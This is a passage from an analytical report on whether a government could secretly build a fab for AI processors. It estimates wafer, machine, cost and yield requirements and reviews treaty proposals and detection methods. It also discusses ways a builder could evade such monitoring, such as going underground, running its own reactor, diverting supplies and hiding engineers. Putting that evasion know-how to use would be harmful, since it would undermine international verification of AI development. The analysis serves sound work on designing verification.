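The smoke particles might be less of a problem than they seem. A cigarette gives off very roughly a trillion, and a cigar more. Diluting a trillion particles to the ISO 6 limit takes a million cubic metres of clean air. The large ESPROS clean room could supply that in about a quarter of an hour if filters covered its whole ceiling. Wafers in closed pods would be safe in the meantime.

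Vapours would do more harm. Cigar smoke contains ammonia, and even traces of it spoil DUV patterns. Damnang2 adds that organic compounds from smoke and grease damage the mirrors in EUV machines. Sealing the wafers more tightly does not fully solve the problem. According to Pfeiffer Vacuum's *Contamination*, the main source of vapours inside a pod is the wafers themselves, which give off chemicals left over from the previous step.

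Technicians also have to open the machines. NY Creates' *Cleanroom Tool Maintenance*, the procedure at a research fab in Albany, New York, has special rules for work that opens a vacuum chamber or removes a pump. Such work exposes the machine's inner surfaces, which will later surround the wafers, to the air and people in the hall. MKS's *Cleanroom Ultra-clean Air Delivery* estimates that a person standing still sheds 100,000 particles a minute that are 0.3 micrometres or larger, and someone walking slowly sheds 5 million. In a fab with over a thousand machines, some are probably open at any given time. A portable clean tent around each open machine would help, but the technician inside still could not smoke a cigar.

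Sealed pods also don't prevent vibration or temperature changes, which can misalign a pattern even on a clean wafer. In *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers*, written for a clean-room trade journal, Hornbeck (2026) concludes that better containment could shrink the cleanest areas but not eliminate them. This seems right, but shrinking those areas would not make a fab much easier to hide, because the fab would still need nearly all the same machines, pumps, chillers and power lines.

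### Chips from a garage

Zeloof began making chips in a garage in New Jersey and eventually made some with more than 1,000 transistors, according to Clarke's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran*. The smallest features Zeloof patterned were about 300 nm wide, but the transistors had gates of about 10 micrometres, similar to those in Intel's first processor in 1971. An EUV scanner can print 13 nm features, and ASML's newest model can print 8 nm features, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Even a pattern with 300 nm features fits only roughly 1/500 as many in the same area as one with 13 nm features.

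In 2022 Zeloof founded Atomic Semi with Jim Keller, who has designed processors for AMD, Apple and Tesla. The company has since moved to Texas and renamed itself Fab2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. It wants to mass-produce small fabs that can make a prototype chip in hours, and it builds all its own tools, including pumps and valves. It reportedly raised $15 million in 2023, about a twentieth of the price of one of ASML's more expensive scanners, and had about 84 employees in May 2026.

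Japan's Minimal Fab is further along. Researchers at the national institute AIST designed a line of machines, each about 30 cm wide. Each machine processes one 12.5 mm wafer at a time, and a typical step takes about a minute. The wafers travel in small sealed carriers, so the line needs no clean room. A complete line was meant to cost a few million dollars. Researchers and companies use the machines to make small batches of sensors and simple circuits.

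Minimal Fab is the best evidence for Musk's idea, since it protects the wafer itself instead of keeping the whole room clean. But its features are around 500 nm wide, the industry's level in the early 1990s, and at 2 nm much smaller particles can ruin a chip. Each wafer also has an area of only about 1.2 cm², less than a sixth of the area Bernstein assumes for a single Nvidia processor, so the line could not make an AI processor that large even if its patterns were fine enough.

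### Hours per wafer

Electron-beam writing can make much finer features than either, below 10 nm in a good laboratory. The machine steers a thin beam of electrons across the resist and draws the pattern directly, so it needs no mask. Atomic Semi says its laboratory has such machines. These machines cost several million dollars each, far less than an EUV scanner, but they are extremely slow because a single beam draws every feature in turn.

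The time for one layer depends on how much electric charge the resist needs and how fast the beam delivers it:

time = charge per area × area written ÷ beam current.

A typical resist needs about 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², and if the pattern covers half of it, the beam has to write 353 cm². A strong beam for fine work carries about 100 nanoamperes. The time is therefore

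(100 × 10⁻⁶ × 353) ÷ (100 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 353,000 seconds, or 98 hours.

ASML's standard EUV scanner exposes 230 wafers an hour, which makes it about 22,500 times as fast as the electron beam. The real gap is larger, because this comparison leaves out the time the electron-beam machine spends moving the wafer and checking alignment. A stronger beam would not help much, since electrons repel one another and the beam spreads out. For the finest patterns, engineers often use about 1 nanoampere, and at that current one layer on one wafer would take more than a year.

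About 80 processors the size of Huawei's Ascend fit on a wafer. If each needed 20 layers of fine patterns, one electron-beam machine at 100 nanoamperes would finish about one processor a day. Huawei wanted 1.6 million in 2026. Making that many would take about 4,500 of these machines running all year, even if every chip worked. A single EUV scanner could expose the same layers in about ten weeks. A small fab could therefore make a handful of advanced processors for testing, or for a very specialised military use, but not enough to train a large AI system.

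Toolmakers have tried to solve this by using many beams at once. The machines that write the masks for EUV scanners use about 260,000 beams, but each is very weak, and a mask still takes around 10 hours. That is acceptable for a mask, which can then print thousands of wafers. The Dutch company Mapper tried to build a similar machine for wafers but went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML then bought its patents.

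### Stamps and X-rays

Nanoimprint avoids the problem by copying a whole pattern at once. The machine puts tiny drops of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a quartz stamp into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. A factory can use a slow electron beam to make the original stamp, because it needs only one original per design and can then copy it.

Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023 that prints 14 nm features, and it shipped one to a research institute in Texas in 2024. Its chief executive said the price would have one digit fewer than an EUV machine's. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a speck of dirt can damage the stamp, which then prints the same flaw on every chip. Lining up successive layers is also difficult. Memory makers have shown the most interest, partly because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

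Other start-ups are working on new sources of light. Substrate, an American company, announced in October 2025 that it had printed 12 nm features with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It had raised $100 million and hoped to make chips in its own fabs by 2028. It has much left to prove, because printing a few fine lines is far easier than aligning dozens of layers at high speed. Another American company, xLight, is developing an accelerator that would feed EUV light to several scanners at once. The accelerator would make ASML's scanners more productive, but a builder would still need those scanners.

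| Method | Finest features | Wafer | Speed | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's garage | about 300 nm | small pieces of silicon | a few chips at a time | mostly second-hand equipment | led to Fab2 |
| Fab2 | not announced | much smaller than 300 mm | a prototype in hours (aim) | $15 million raised in 2023 | developing its first fabs |
| Minimal Fab | about 500 nm | 12.5 mm | about a minute per step | a few million dollars per line | in use for small batches |
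| Electron beam | under 10 nm | up to 300 mm | days or more per layer | several million dollars per machine | standard for masks and research |
| Canon nanoimprint | 14 nm | 300 mm | up to about 100 wafers an hour | probably tens of millions of dollars | research and trials |
| Substrate's X-rays | 12 nm, according to the company | 300 mm | not announced | $100 million raised by 2025 | chips planned for 2028 |
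| ASML's EUV scanners | 13 nm, or 8 nm for the newest | 300 mm | 230 wafers an hour (standard model) | $150 million to $400 million | volume production |

Of these alternatives, nanoimprint seems closest to changing what a fab without EUV could do, because it is already fast enough and needs none of Zeiss's EUV mirrors. It still produces too many flaws, and its alignment is not good enough, to make large processors at a useful yield. If those problems were solved, foreign governments could no longer rely on ASML's count of its scanners, though Canon would still know who had bought its machines.

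An electron-beam machine thousands of times faster than today's would be a bigger change, especially if a company like Fab2 could build it along with everything else in the fab, because investigators would then have no outside toolmaker to ask about a suspicious order. Fab2 has not shown that it can make such a machine, or that its small fabs can match the thousand or so specialised tools that etch, coat, polish and inspect wafers in a leading-edge plant.

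## How large a secret fab would have to be

None of the small-fab methods can yet make AI processors in large numbers, so a government that wanted to make them secretly would need a conventional line of full-size machines. Suppose it wants 100,000 accelerators a year comparable to Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Some of the inputs to this hypothetical case are rough, but it gives an idea of the smallest plant that could make that many.

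### From processors to wafers

Each H100 has one processor die with an area of 814 mm² and 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip. TSMC makes it on a version of its 5 nm process. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) gives a formula for the number of dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A).

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72, which would reduce the number of wafers needed by an eighth.

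Not all 63 will work. The simplest yield formula assumes that chip-killing flaws land on the wafer at random:

yield = exp(−A × D),

where D is the defect density, the average number of such flaws per square centimetre. At 0.1 flaws per cm², an 8.14 cm² die has 0.814 flaws on average, and 44% of dies have none. Each wafer then gives 28 good processors. The government needs about 3,600 wafers a year, or 300 a month.

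That is about 1% of the capacity of one of TSMC's Arizona fabs, and 0.2% of the 150,000 wafers a month that TSMC was rumoured to be making at 5 nm in 2022, a figure cited in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

At 0.5 flaws per cm², the average die has four flaws and only 1.7% of dies have none. Each wafer gives about one good processor, so the fab has to start 7,700 wafers a month, 26 times as many as at 0.1 flaws per cm².

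### Clusters of flaws and spare circuits

The simple formula is too pessimistic about bad processes, because real flaws tend to cluster. Ten flaws on one die ruin one processor, while ten flaws on ten dies ruin ten. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore prefers a formula that allows for clustering:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α).

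A smaller α means stronger clustering. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design* uses values from 2 to 5 for a 28 nm process, while *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 10 for 7 nm. At 0.5 flaws per cm², clustering raises the yield from 1.7% to 7.6% if α is 3, but only to 3.3% if α is 10.

Large AI processors also have spare computing units, so the manufacturer can turn off a flawed one and still sell the processor. The H100's die contains 144 identical units, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 switched on, or 114 in a cheaper version. A flaw in the circuits that connect the die's parts may still ruin the processor. If spare units could make up for every flaw in half of the die's area, only the other half would count in the formula.

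The table gives the number of wafers a month needed for 100,000 processors a year under each assumption.

| Flaws per cm² | Random flaws | Clustered flaws (α = 3) | Random flaws, half the die repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 270 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 670 | 490 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 7,700 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 450,000 | 6,800 | 7,700 |

The 450,000 in the bottom row is more than the world's output of advanced logic wafers in 2025. No manufacturer would try to make such a large die on such a bad process, but the figure shows how unreliable the simple formula is in that case.

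A designer could also divide the processor into smaller dies, called chiplets, and discard only the faulty ones. A wafer holds 300 chiplets of about 204 mm² each, and 36% of them work even at 0.5 flaws per cm². At four chiplets per processor, that is enough for 27 processors, so the need falls from 7,700 wafers a month back to about 300. The real saving would be smaller, because the chiplets need extra circuits to communicate and some processors would fail in assembly. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplets, finds that the best chiplet size depends on the defect density, and that small chiplets lose some of their advantage in small production runs if each needs a different design and its own masks.

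It is hard to know which row of the table a new fab would be in. Manufacturers guard their yield data, as *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) notes, so outsiders mostly work with estimates. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives 0.09 flaws per cm² for TSMC's 7 nm process, while *CATCH* generally assumes 0.5 for 3 nm.

SMIC's reported 40% yield on advanced chips could imply very different flaw densities, depending on which chips it refers to. For large Ascend processors, the simple formula gives about 0.14 flaws per cm². For phone processors of about 1.1 cm², it gives about 0.8. In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported rumours that SMIC's yields on large AI chips were poor, which makes the lower figure look optimistic.

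### One machine of every kind

A fab with a good process needs very few wafers but still needs many machines. At 2,000 steps per wafer, 300 wafers a month means 600,000 wafer-steps, or about 820 an hour. If each machine handled 50 wafers an hour and could do any job, about 16 would be enough, but the fab needs at least one machine of every kind.

At 300 wafers a month, the lithography scanner would be idle most of the time. If the process has 15 EUV layers and the scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour, the work takes 30 hours a month. A scanner that works 84% of the time, the figure used in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, is available for about 610 hours a month. With 25 EUV layers, the work would still take only 50 hours. At 7,700 wafers a month and 15 layers, it would take 770 hours, and the fab would need a second scanner.

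Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, is the best guide to the minimum set of machines a secret fab would need. Its first plant required more than 200 machines for lithography, etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and may add machines before production begins. H100-class processors use an older process than 2 nm, so a fab making them might need somewhat fewer machines.

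A plant with about 200 machines would have a sixth as many as a typical Intel fab. If floor space and electricity fell in proportion, it would have roughly 6,000 m² of clean room and draw 20 megawatts. The clean room would be a little more than twice the size of the large one at ESPROS. Putting it and all the plant's services underground would mean excavating around 160,000 m³ of rock, five times the volume of the main ESPROS cavern. The plant would be much smaller than TSMC's in Arizona but still a large industrial site.

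Rapidus's plant could make about 2 million H100-class processors a year if it processed 6,000 wafers a month with 0.1 defects per cm². If the defect rate were 0.5 per cm², the same machines would make fewer than 80,000.

### The price of a pilot line

One way to estimate the cost of 200 machines is to start with the $14 billion equipment budget in TSMC's application for a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas. If that fab had as many machines as a typical Intel plant, they would average roughly $12 million each, and 200 would cost $2.4 billion. This is probably too low, because a large fab buys many copies of its cheaper machines, which lowers the average.

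The budget of a project at the Belgian research centre imec suggests a higher figure. The project, NanoIC, has €2.5 billion, according to Techzine's *Imec opens NanoIC line for ultra-advanced chips*. imec says the project will add almost 100 machines to its pilot line, a small line for developing new processes. That is about €25 million a machine, or €5 billion for 200. This may be too high, since the budget probably also covers research and the machines include ASML's most expensive scanner.

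The 100 machines are also additions to a line that already worked, so imec's project does not suggest that 100 machines are enough to start a line from nothing. *Imec inaugurates NanoIC pilot line* describes a 2,000 m² clean-room extension opened in February 2026, and *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* mentions plans for another 4,000 m².

A reasonable estimate for the machines is therefore $3 billion to $6 billion. If the building takes 38% of the budget, as in the Brazos County application, the whole fab would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A fab with 1% of the output of a full-size 2 nm fab would still cost perhaps a quarter as much.

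Rapidus has needed more than that. Japanese government support for the company had reached 1.72 trillion yen (about €10.5 billion) by the time its pilot line started in 2025, according to heise online's *2 nm production*. Support rose to 2.45 trillion yen (about $15 billion) in April 2026, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*, and the company had still not sold a mass-produced chip. Rapidus estimates that it will need around 4 trillion yen to reach 25,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. Kyodo News (2025) reported that Rapidus had raised its estimate of total investment from 5 trillion yen to 7 trillion.

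Suppose the secret fab also costs $15 billion and runs for five years before it is out of date. At 100,000 processors a year, the plant alone costs $30,000 per processor, roughly what buyers have paid for a complete H100. A government might accept that, but at 10,000 a year the cost rises to $300,000 per processor, and smuggling them would be much cheaper.

### Memory, packaging and masks

An H100 also has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holding 80 gigabytes in total, so the government would need 500,000 stacks a year. A 16-gigabyte stack usually has eight memory dies on top of a base die. That makes 4.5 million dies a year. If each die is about 110 mm² and 70% of them work, the yield Bernstein assumed for memory in its Terafab estimate, making them would take about 900 wafers a month.

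The memory would therefore need three times as many wafers as the processors, even with a good process. Memory also requires its own process and machines, so it would probably need a second clean room. The builder then has to join the dies without damaging them. If each of the eight memory dies in a stack has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 92% of stacks survive, but if the chance is 95%, only 66% do.

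Packaging adds a third production line. The layer of silicon wiring under the processor and its memory has to be about 1,500 mm², so only 30 fit on a wafer. Making 100,000 a year takes at least 280 wafers a month. The wiring is far coarser than the processor's, but the connections between the parts are hard to make. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes a research design in which more than 99.99% of connections work. Each chiplet has over 2,000 of them, so only 81% of chiplets have every connection working.

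Rapidus has a separate site for packaging research, a clean room at a nearby Seiko Epson plant. Packaging received nearly a fifth of the state support announced in April 2026. Rapidus (2026) also describes an analysis centre next to the fab for examining chips and testing their reliability. A secret builder would need some equivalent of both facilities.

The fab would also need masks. A 3 nm design uses 100 to 120 or more, including 20 to 25 for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus to reportedly install 10 EUV chipmaking tools*. At around 10 hours a mask, one mask writer would need about six weeks to make a full set. If the engineers found a mistake in the design, they would have to remake some of the masks. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of masks over millions of chips, but this government would have only 100,000 a year.

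Spare machines are another expense. A small fab can wait a few days for a repair because most of its machines are lightly used, but a machine could stay broken indefinitely if no supplier would sell the fab the part it needed. The builder would therefore want a second copy of any machine it could not repair at home, starting with the scanner.

A fab that made fewer wafers would use smaller quantities of gases and chemicals, but it would still need very pure supplies of every one. Its electricity use would fall much less than its output, because fans, pumps and chillers keep running even when there are no wafers to process.

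### Learning to make good chips

The difference between 300 and 7,700 wafers a month is mostly experience. Rapidus, a newcomer, has struggled despite having a lot of help. It sent about 150 engineers to IBM in the United States for training, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). It licensed IBM's process, and IBM has around 10 engineers at the plant. In 2024 the company was hiring 20 to 30 people a month. The Government of Japan (2024) expected several hundred engineers to work at the plant, and reported that ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials planned bases around it.

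With that support, construction went quickly. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025, according to its announcement on Design & Reuse. The first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024 and exposed a wafer about three months later. In July 2025 the company announced working 2 nm transistors.

Circuits have proved much harder to make than single transistors. Rapidus was due to demonstrate working SRAM, a type of memory built into processors, by summer 2026. It had reportedly still not done so in November, 16 months after its first transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. It was also trying to control particles in its clean room. On 3 December Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production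 start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company says customers have become more demanding, and it still plans to make other chips in the year ending March 2028.

TSMC also needs years, although it starts with far more experience. Its 2 nm process achieved a yield of over 50% on a test memory in April 2023, over 80% a year later and over 90% in May 2025, about half a year before volume production began. Even 90% on a test memory is far from enough for a good yield on an H100-sized die, because the memory covers only a few square millimetres. At 0.1 flaws per cm², a 7 mm² block should work 99.3% of the time.

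A secret fab making 300 wafers a month would also learn more slowly, because it would have about 1% as many wafers to study as an Arizona fab. Engineers improve a process by changing something, running wafers and finding out what went wrong. Each wafer takes about three months, so even a well-run team sees the full result of a change only a few times a year. The secret fab could run several thousand wafers a month while its team was learning, but then it would lose much of the benefit of needing so few.

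The H100's process is older than 2 nm and is already known to work, which should save a newcomer some time. But a secret builder would have no company like IBM to train its staff and no toolmakers nearby. Five years from the start of construction to a good yield on a large die seems optimistic, and ten would not be surprising.

### An older process without EUV

The government could avoid EUV by copying Nvidia's previous accelerator, the A100, which TSMC made on its 7 nm process. Nvidia's white paper lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training, compared with about 1,000 trillion for the H100. Matching 100,000 H100s would therefore take about 320,000 A100s.

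The A100's die is about 826 mm², so 62 fit on a wafer. At 0.09 flaws per cm², 48% of the dies work, and the fab needs about 900 wafers a month. That is three times the earlier figure but still under 4% of an Arizona fab's capacity. At 0.5 flaws per cm², the fab would need 27,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the Arizona fab's full capacity.

With the lower defect density, lithography still would not limit the fab's output. At 100 exposures per wafer, the fab would make about 1.1 million exposures a year, less than half of what one immersion DUV machine can do in theory.

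The older process saves little on the plant. It replaces one or two EUV scanners with cheaper DUV machines but needs more etching and deposition, and the rest of the tool set is similar. It also worsens the memory shortage, because each A100 has its own stacks and the government would need about 1.6 million a year. Its main advantage is that DUV machines are much easier to get.

### Ten thousand, a hundred thousand or a million

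The same calculations for smaller and larger targets give:

| | 10,000 H100s a year | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month at 0.1 flaws per cm² | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wafers a month at 0.5 flaws per cm² | 770 | 7,700 | 77,000 |
| Same computing power from A100s, at 0.09 flaws per cm² | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Same computing power from A100s, at 0.5 flaws per cm² | 2,700 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
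| Memory stacks a year for the H100s | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Electricity to run one year's H100s | 10 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Share of the world's AI chips | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Time to perform 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |

The electricity figures and the world total of 20.2 million AI chips come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last row assumes the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the strictest would set the limit at 10²⁴. A government with 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three days.

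One year's output of 100,000 H100s would have matched the largest AI clusters of October 2024, which had about 100,000 processors according to Patel and colleagues. That is now small compared with the two data-centre projects proposed near Phoenix, which could draw 3,300 megawatts, enough for more than 3 million H100s. Newer chips also do more work with the same power. To keep up with the leading AI companies, a government would need something closer to the right-hand column. The 100,000 H100s would also use about five times as much electricity as the plant that made their processors.

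With a good process, making a million processors a year takes only 3,000 wafers a month. That would keep about 160 machines fully busy, so a line of around 200 could nearly manage it, with extra copies of the busiest ones. A fab making 10,000 processors a year would need almost the same machines, but they would be idle nearly all the time. So a government that could build the smaller fab would have little reason to stop at 10,000, unless it ran out of memory chips.

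Defect density and die size affect the number of wafers needed far more than anything else, and the number of different machines determines how small the plant can be. The speed of the scanner and the exact number of dies on a wafer hardly matter. If the builder could buy good memory and packaging, the plant might cost half as much as a full-size fab, or less, but most of that saving would disappear if the builder had to develop those too.

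Going from 100,000 processors to 10,000 removes almost no machines from the fab. This partly contradicts Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect covert fabs to become feasible as dangerous AI systems need less computing power, because the required fab will become smaller and simpler. A fab would become much simpler only if the AI systems could run on chips from a considerably older process, such as 28 nm. Many more companies know how to make those chips, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design* gives just 0.03 to 0.05 flaws per cm² for 28 nm.

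## Proposals to monitor chip production

A secret fab would matter most under a treaty that limited AI chips everywhere, because it could supply chips that no inspector knew about. One of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all kinds of thinking. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and track nearly all AI chips. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

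### From the fab to a declared site

Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips. It would track processors and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation at a declared site. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at such a site. A plant would have to stop making AI chips for as long as the body could not track its output.

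The article leaves the methods for monitoring a fab to a future annex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, suggests what the annex might contain. Companies would register their key plants and record who held each component at every stage. Inspectors would audit stocks, interview employees and use cameras, partly to check that a fab had only the capacity its owner claimed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up these inspections within a year if they wanted them badly enough. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include fab inspections, while seven include a register of chip locations.

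The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial model for monitoring fabs. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of certain missile plants, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of those vehicles. Wafers are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. One person can lift a standard box of 25 wafers, which can hold about 700 working H100-class processors. Gate checks at a fab would therefore have to include hand luggage, and inspectors would also need to count the wafers inside the fab.

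Inspectors could recognise most AI processors. Scher and colleagues cite two identifying features, large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory isn't attached until packaging, but before then inspectors could go by the size of the dies. A wafer with 63 large dies looks very different from one with several hundred phone processors. A wafer of smaller AI chiplets would be harder to identify by eye.

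### Why the draft is stricter about machines

Members of the agreement could usually sell AI chips to one another, and the technical body would track each sale. Selling the machines that make AI chips would require unanimous approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy the chips or the machines.

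Scher and colleagues explain the difference by noting that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. A country could join the agreement, use its membership to build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The council could also cap the yearly output of AI chips, so that no member would have much spare capacity if it left.

If a country already had a fab, its withdrawal could become dangerous very quickly. A fab the size of TSMC's in Arizona would produce about 700,000 H100-class processors a month if it made nothing else and had a good process and enough memory and packaging. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the fab could make 8.4 million processors, equal to two-fifths of all the AI chips in the world today. A country without a fab would need at least three years just to build one.

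During the notice period, a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the draft would permit other members to respond with sabotage or military strikes. A determined government might refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The limits on machine sales do not depend on a departing country's cooperation, but they would not remove the machines it already has. China would still have the hundreds of lithography machines it has bought from ASML.

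The draft does not restrict trade between members in machines for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but a scanner that prints phone processors can also print AI processors. A buyer could exploit this gap by misstating what a machine was for, so the draft's annexes would need to close it.

### Signs that a fab leaves outside

The small secret fab estimated earlier would have about 200 machines and 6,000 m² of clean room and draw 20 megawatts. Most published work on detection concerns data centres, but much of it applies to a fab of that size.

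Satellite images would probably show the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. Large data centres are recognisable because their cooling equipment is too big for the building. A 10-megawatt data centre needs about 2,000 m², and 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The small fab would have around 32,000 m² of floor in total, so a cooling tower there would look normal. The fab would be easier to see than a data centre with the same power use, but harder to identify. At Guanlan, too, satellite images showed the buildings but not who owned them.

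Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre, and inspectors could look for fabs on the same visits. A government could also keep the fab off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so one could run the small fab.

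A fab powered by its own reactor would still give off heat. Infrared satellite images can identify buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a sign of a data centre. The method might also find fabs, since they too run around the clock.

Water use is a weaker clue. At a sixth of the Arizona rate, the small fab would take in 3 to 4 million litres a day. If it recycled almost everything except the water that evaporates in its cooling towers, it would need about 700,000 litres a day, roughly what 600 Arizona households use. The chemicals in its waste would reveal more, but an investigator would have to know where to sample.

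### Fluorinated gases in the air

Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A fab's closest equivalent is its fluorinated gases, such as carbon tetrafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride. Fabs use them to etch films and clean machines, and some of the gas escapes. Carbon tetrafluoride stays in the atmosphere for tens of thousands of years.

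Scientists have caught a treaty violation this way before. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China.

A fab releases far less. The chip industry's target for 2020 was to emit fluorinated gases with the warming effect of 0.22 kg of carbon dioxide per square centimetre of wafer. At that rate, a fab that processed 300,000 wafers a year would have the effect of about 47,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

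0.22 kg × 707 cm² × 300,000 ≈ 47 million kg.

Carbon tetrafluoride warms the climate more than 6,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, so 7 tonnes, a thousandth of the Chinese CFC-11 emissions, would be enough to have that effect. A fab making 300 wafers a month would release less than 100 kg a year. Aluminium smelters and known fabs emit the same gas, so distant stations would have almost no chance of detecting one more source. Air samples from just downwind of a suspicious building could still help show what was inside.

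### Purchases, people and informants

A fab is much easier to identify by its equipment orders than by its power use, because few other factories need a lithography scanner. Baker proposes monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a model, since it required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A similar system for chipmaking machines would cover underground fabs as well as those above ground. It would miss machines that a country made for itself, and China is trying to make its own.

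Chemicals and spare parts are harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking materials and components as only moderately feasible and are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips. A fab making 300 wafers a month would also need very small amounts of both. A government could order them for a known fab and send some of each delivery to a hidden one.

Recruitment could expose a fab before it had any machines. Scher and colleagues count about 896,000 employees at ten large chip and hardware companies but think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They suggest monitoring the companies would be cheaper than following individuals. A government could still hide its engineers by giving them false names, as the Shenzhen laboratory did.

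Informants have the best record of exposing hidden plants. By 2023 the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear plants in four countries. Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the fourth country, its inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The draft agreement tries to encourage tips by offering informants and their families asylum and by cancelling any contract that would keep them silent. These promises would be less useful to an engineer who lived under guard at the fab and could not leave the country.

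Building underground would hide some of these signs but not others:

| Sign | If the fab is underground |
|---|---|
| Shape and size of the building | Hidden, but satellites could see the digging, the entrances and any outdoor cooling |
| Electricity from the grid | Still visible in the utility's records, unless the fab has its own power station |
| Heat | Still visible where it leaves the mountain |
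| Water and liquid waste | Still present, though recycling reduces the volume |
| Fluorinated gases | Still in the exhaust, but too faint to detect from far away |
| Purchases of machines and chemicals | Unaffected |
| Recruitment and informants | Unaffected, although isolating the staff would delay leaks |

Excavation would also give observers signs to look for. The small fab and its services would need about 160,000 m³ of excavation, or about 17,000 lorry loads of rock. Over two years, that is about 35 loads each working day, which is normal for a road tunnel. Intelligence agencies also have sensors that detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not show what the space is for. Fordow, in Iran, was an "enigma site" for years because its purpose was unclear.

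### Would anyone notice in time?

Scher and Thiergart rate the detection of unregistered chip plants by intelligence agencies as highly feasible and say it would take less than a year to set up. They explain the rating only briefly, saying that a secret chip supply chain looks very difficult to build and that informants might be enough to expose it. A high rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle to using the method, and is not an estimate of the probability of finding a fab. The rating also assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

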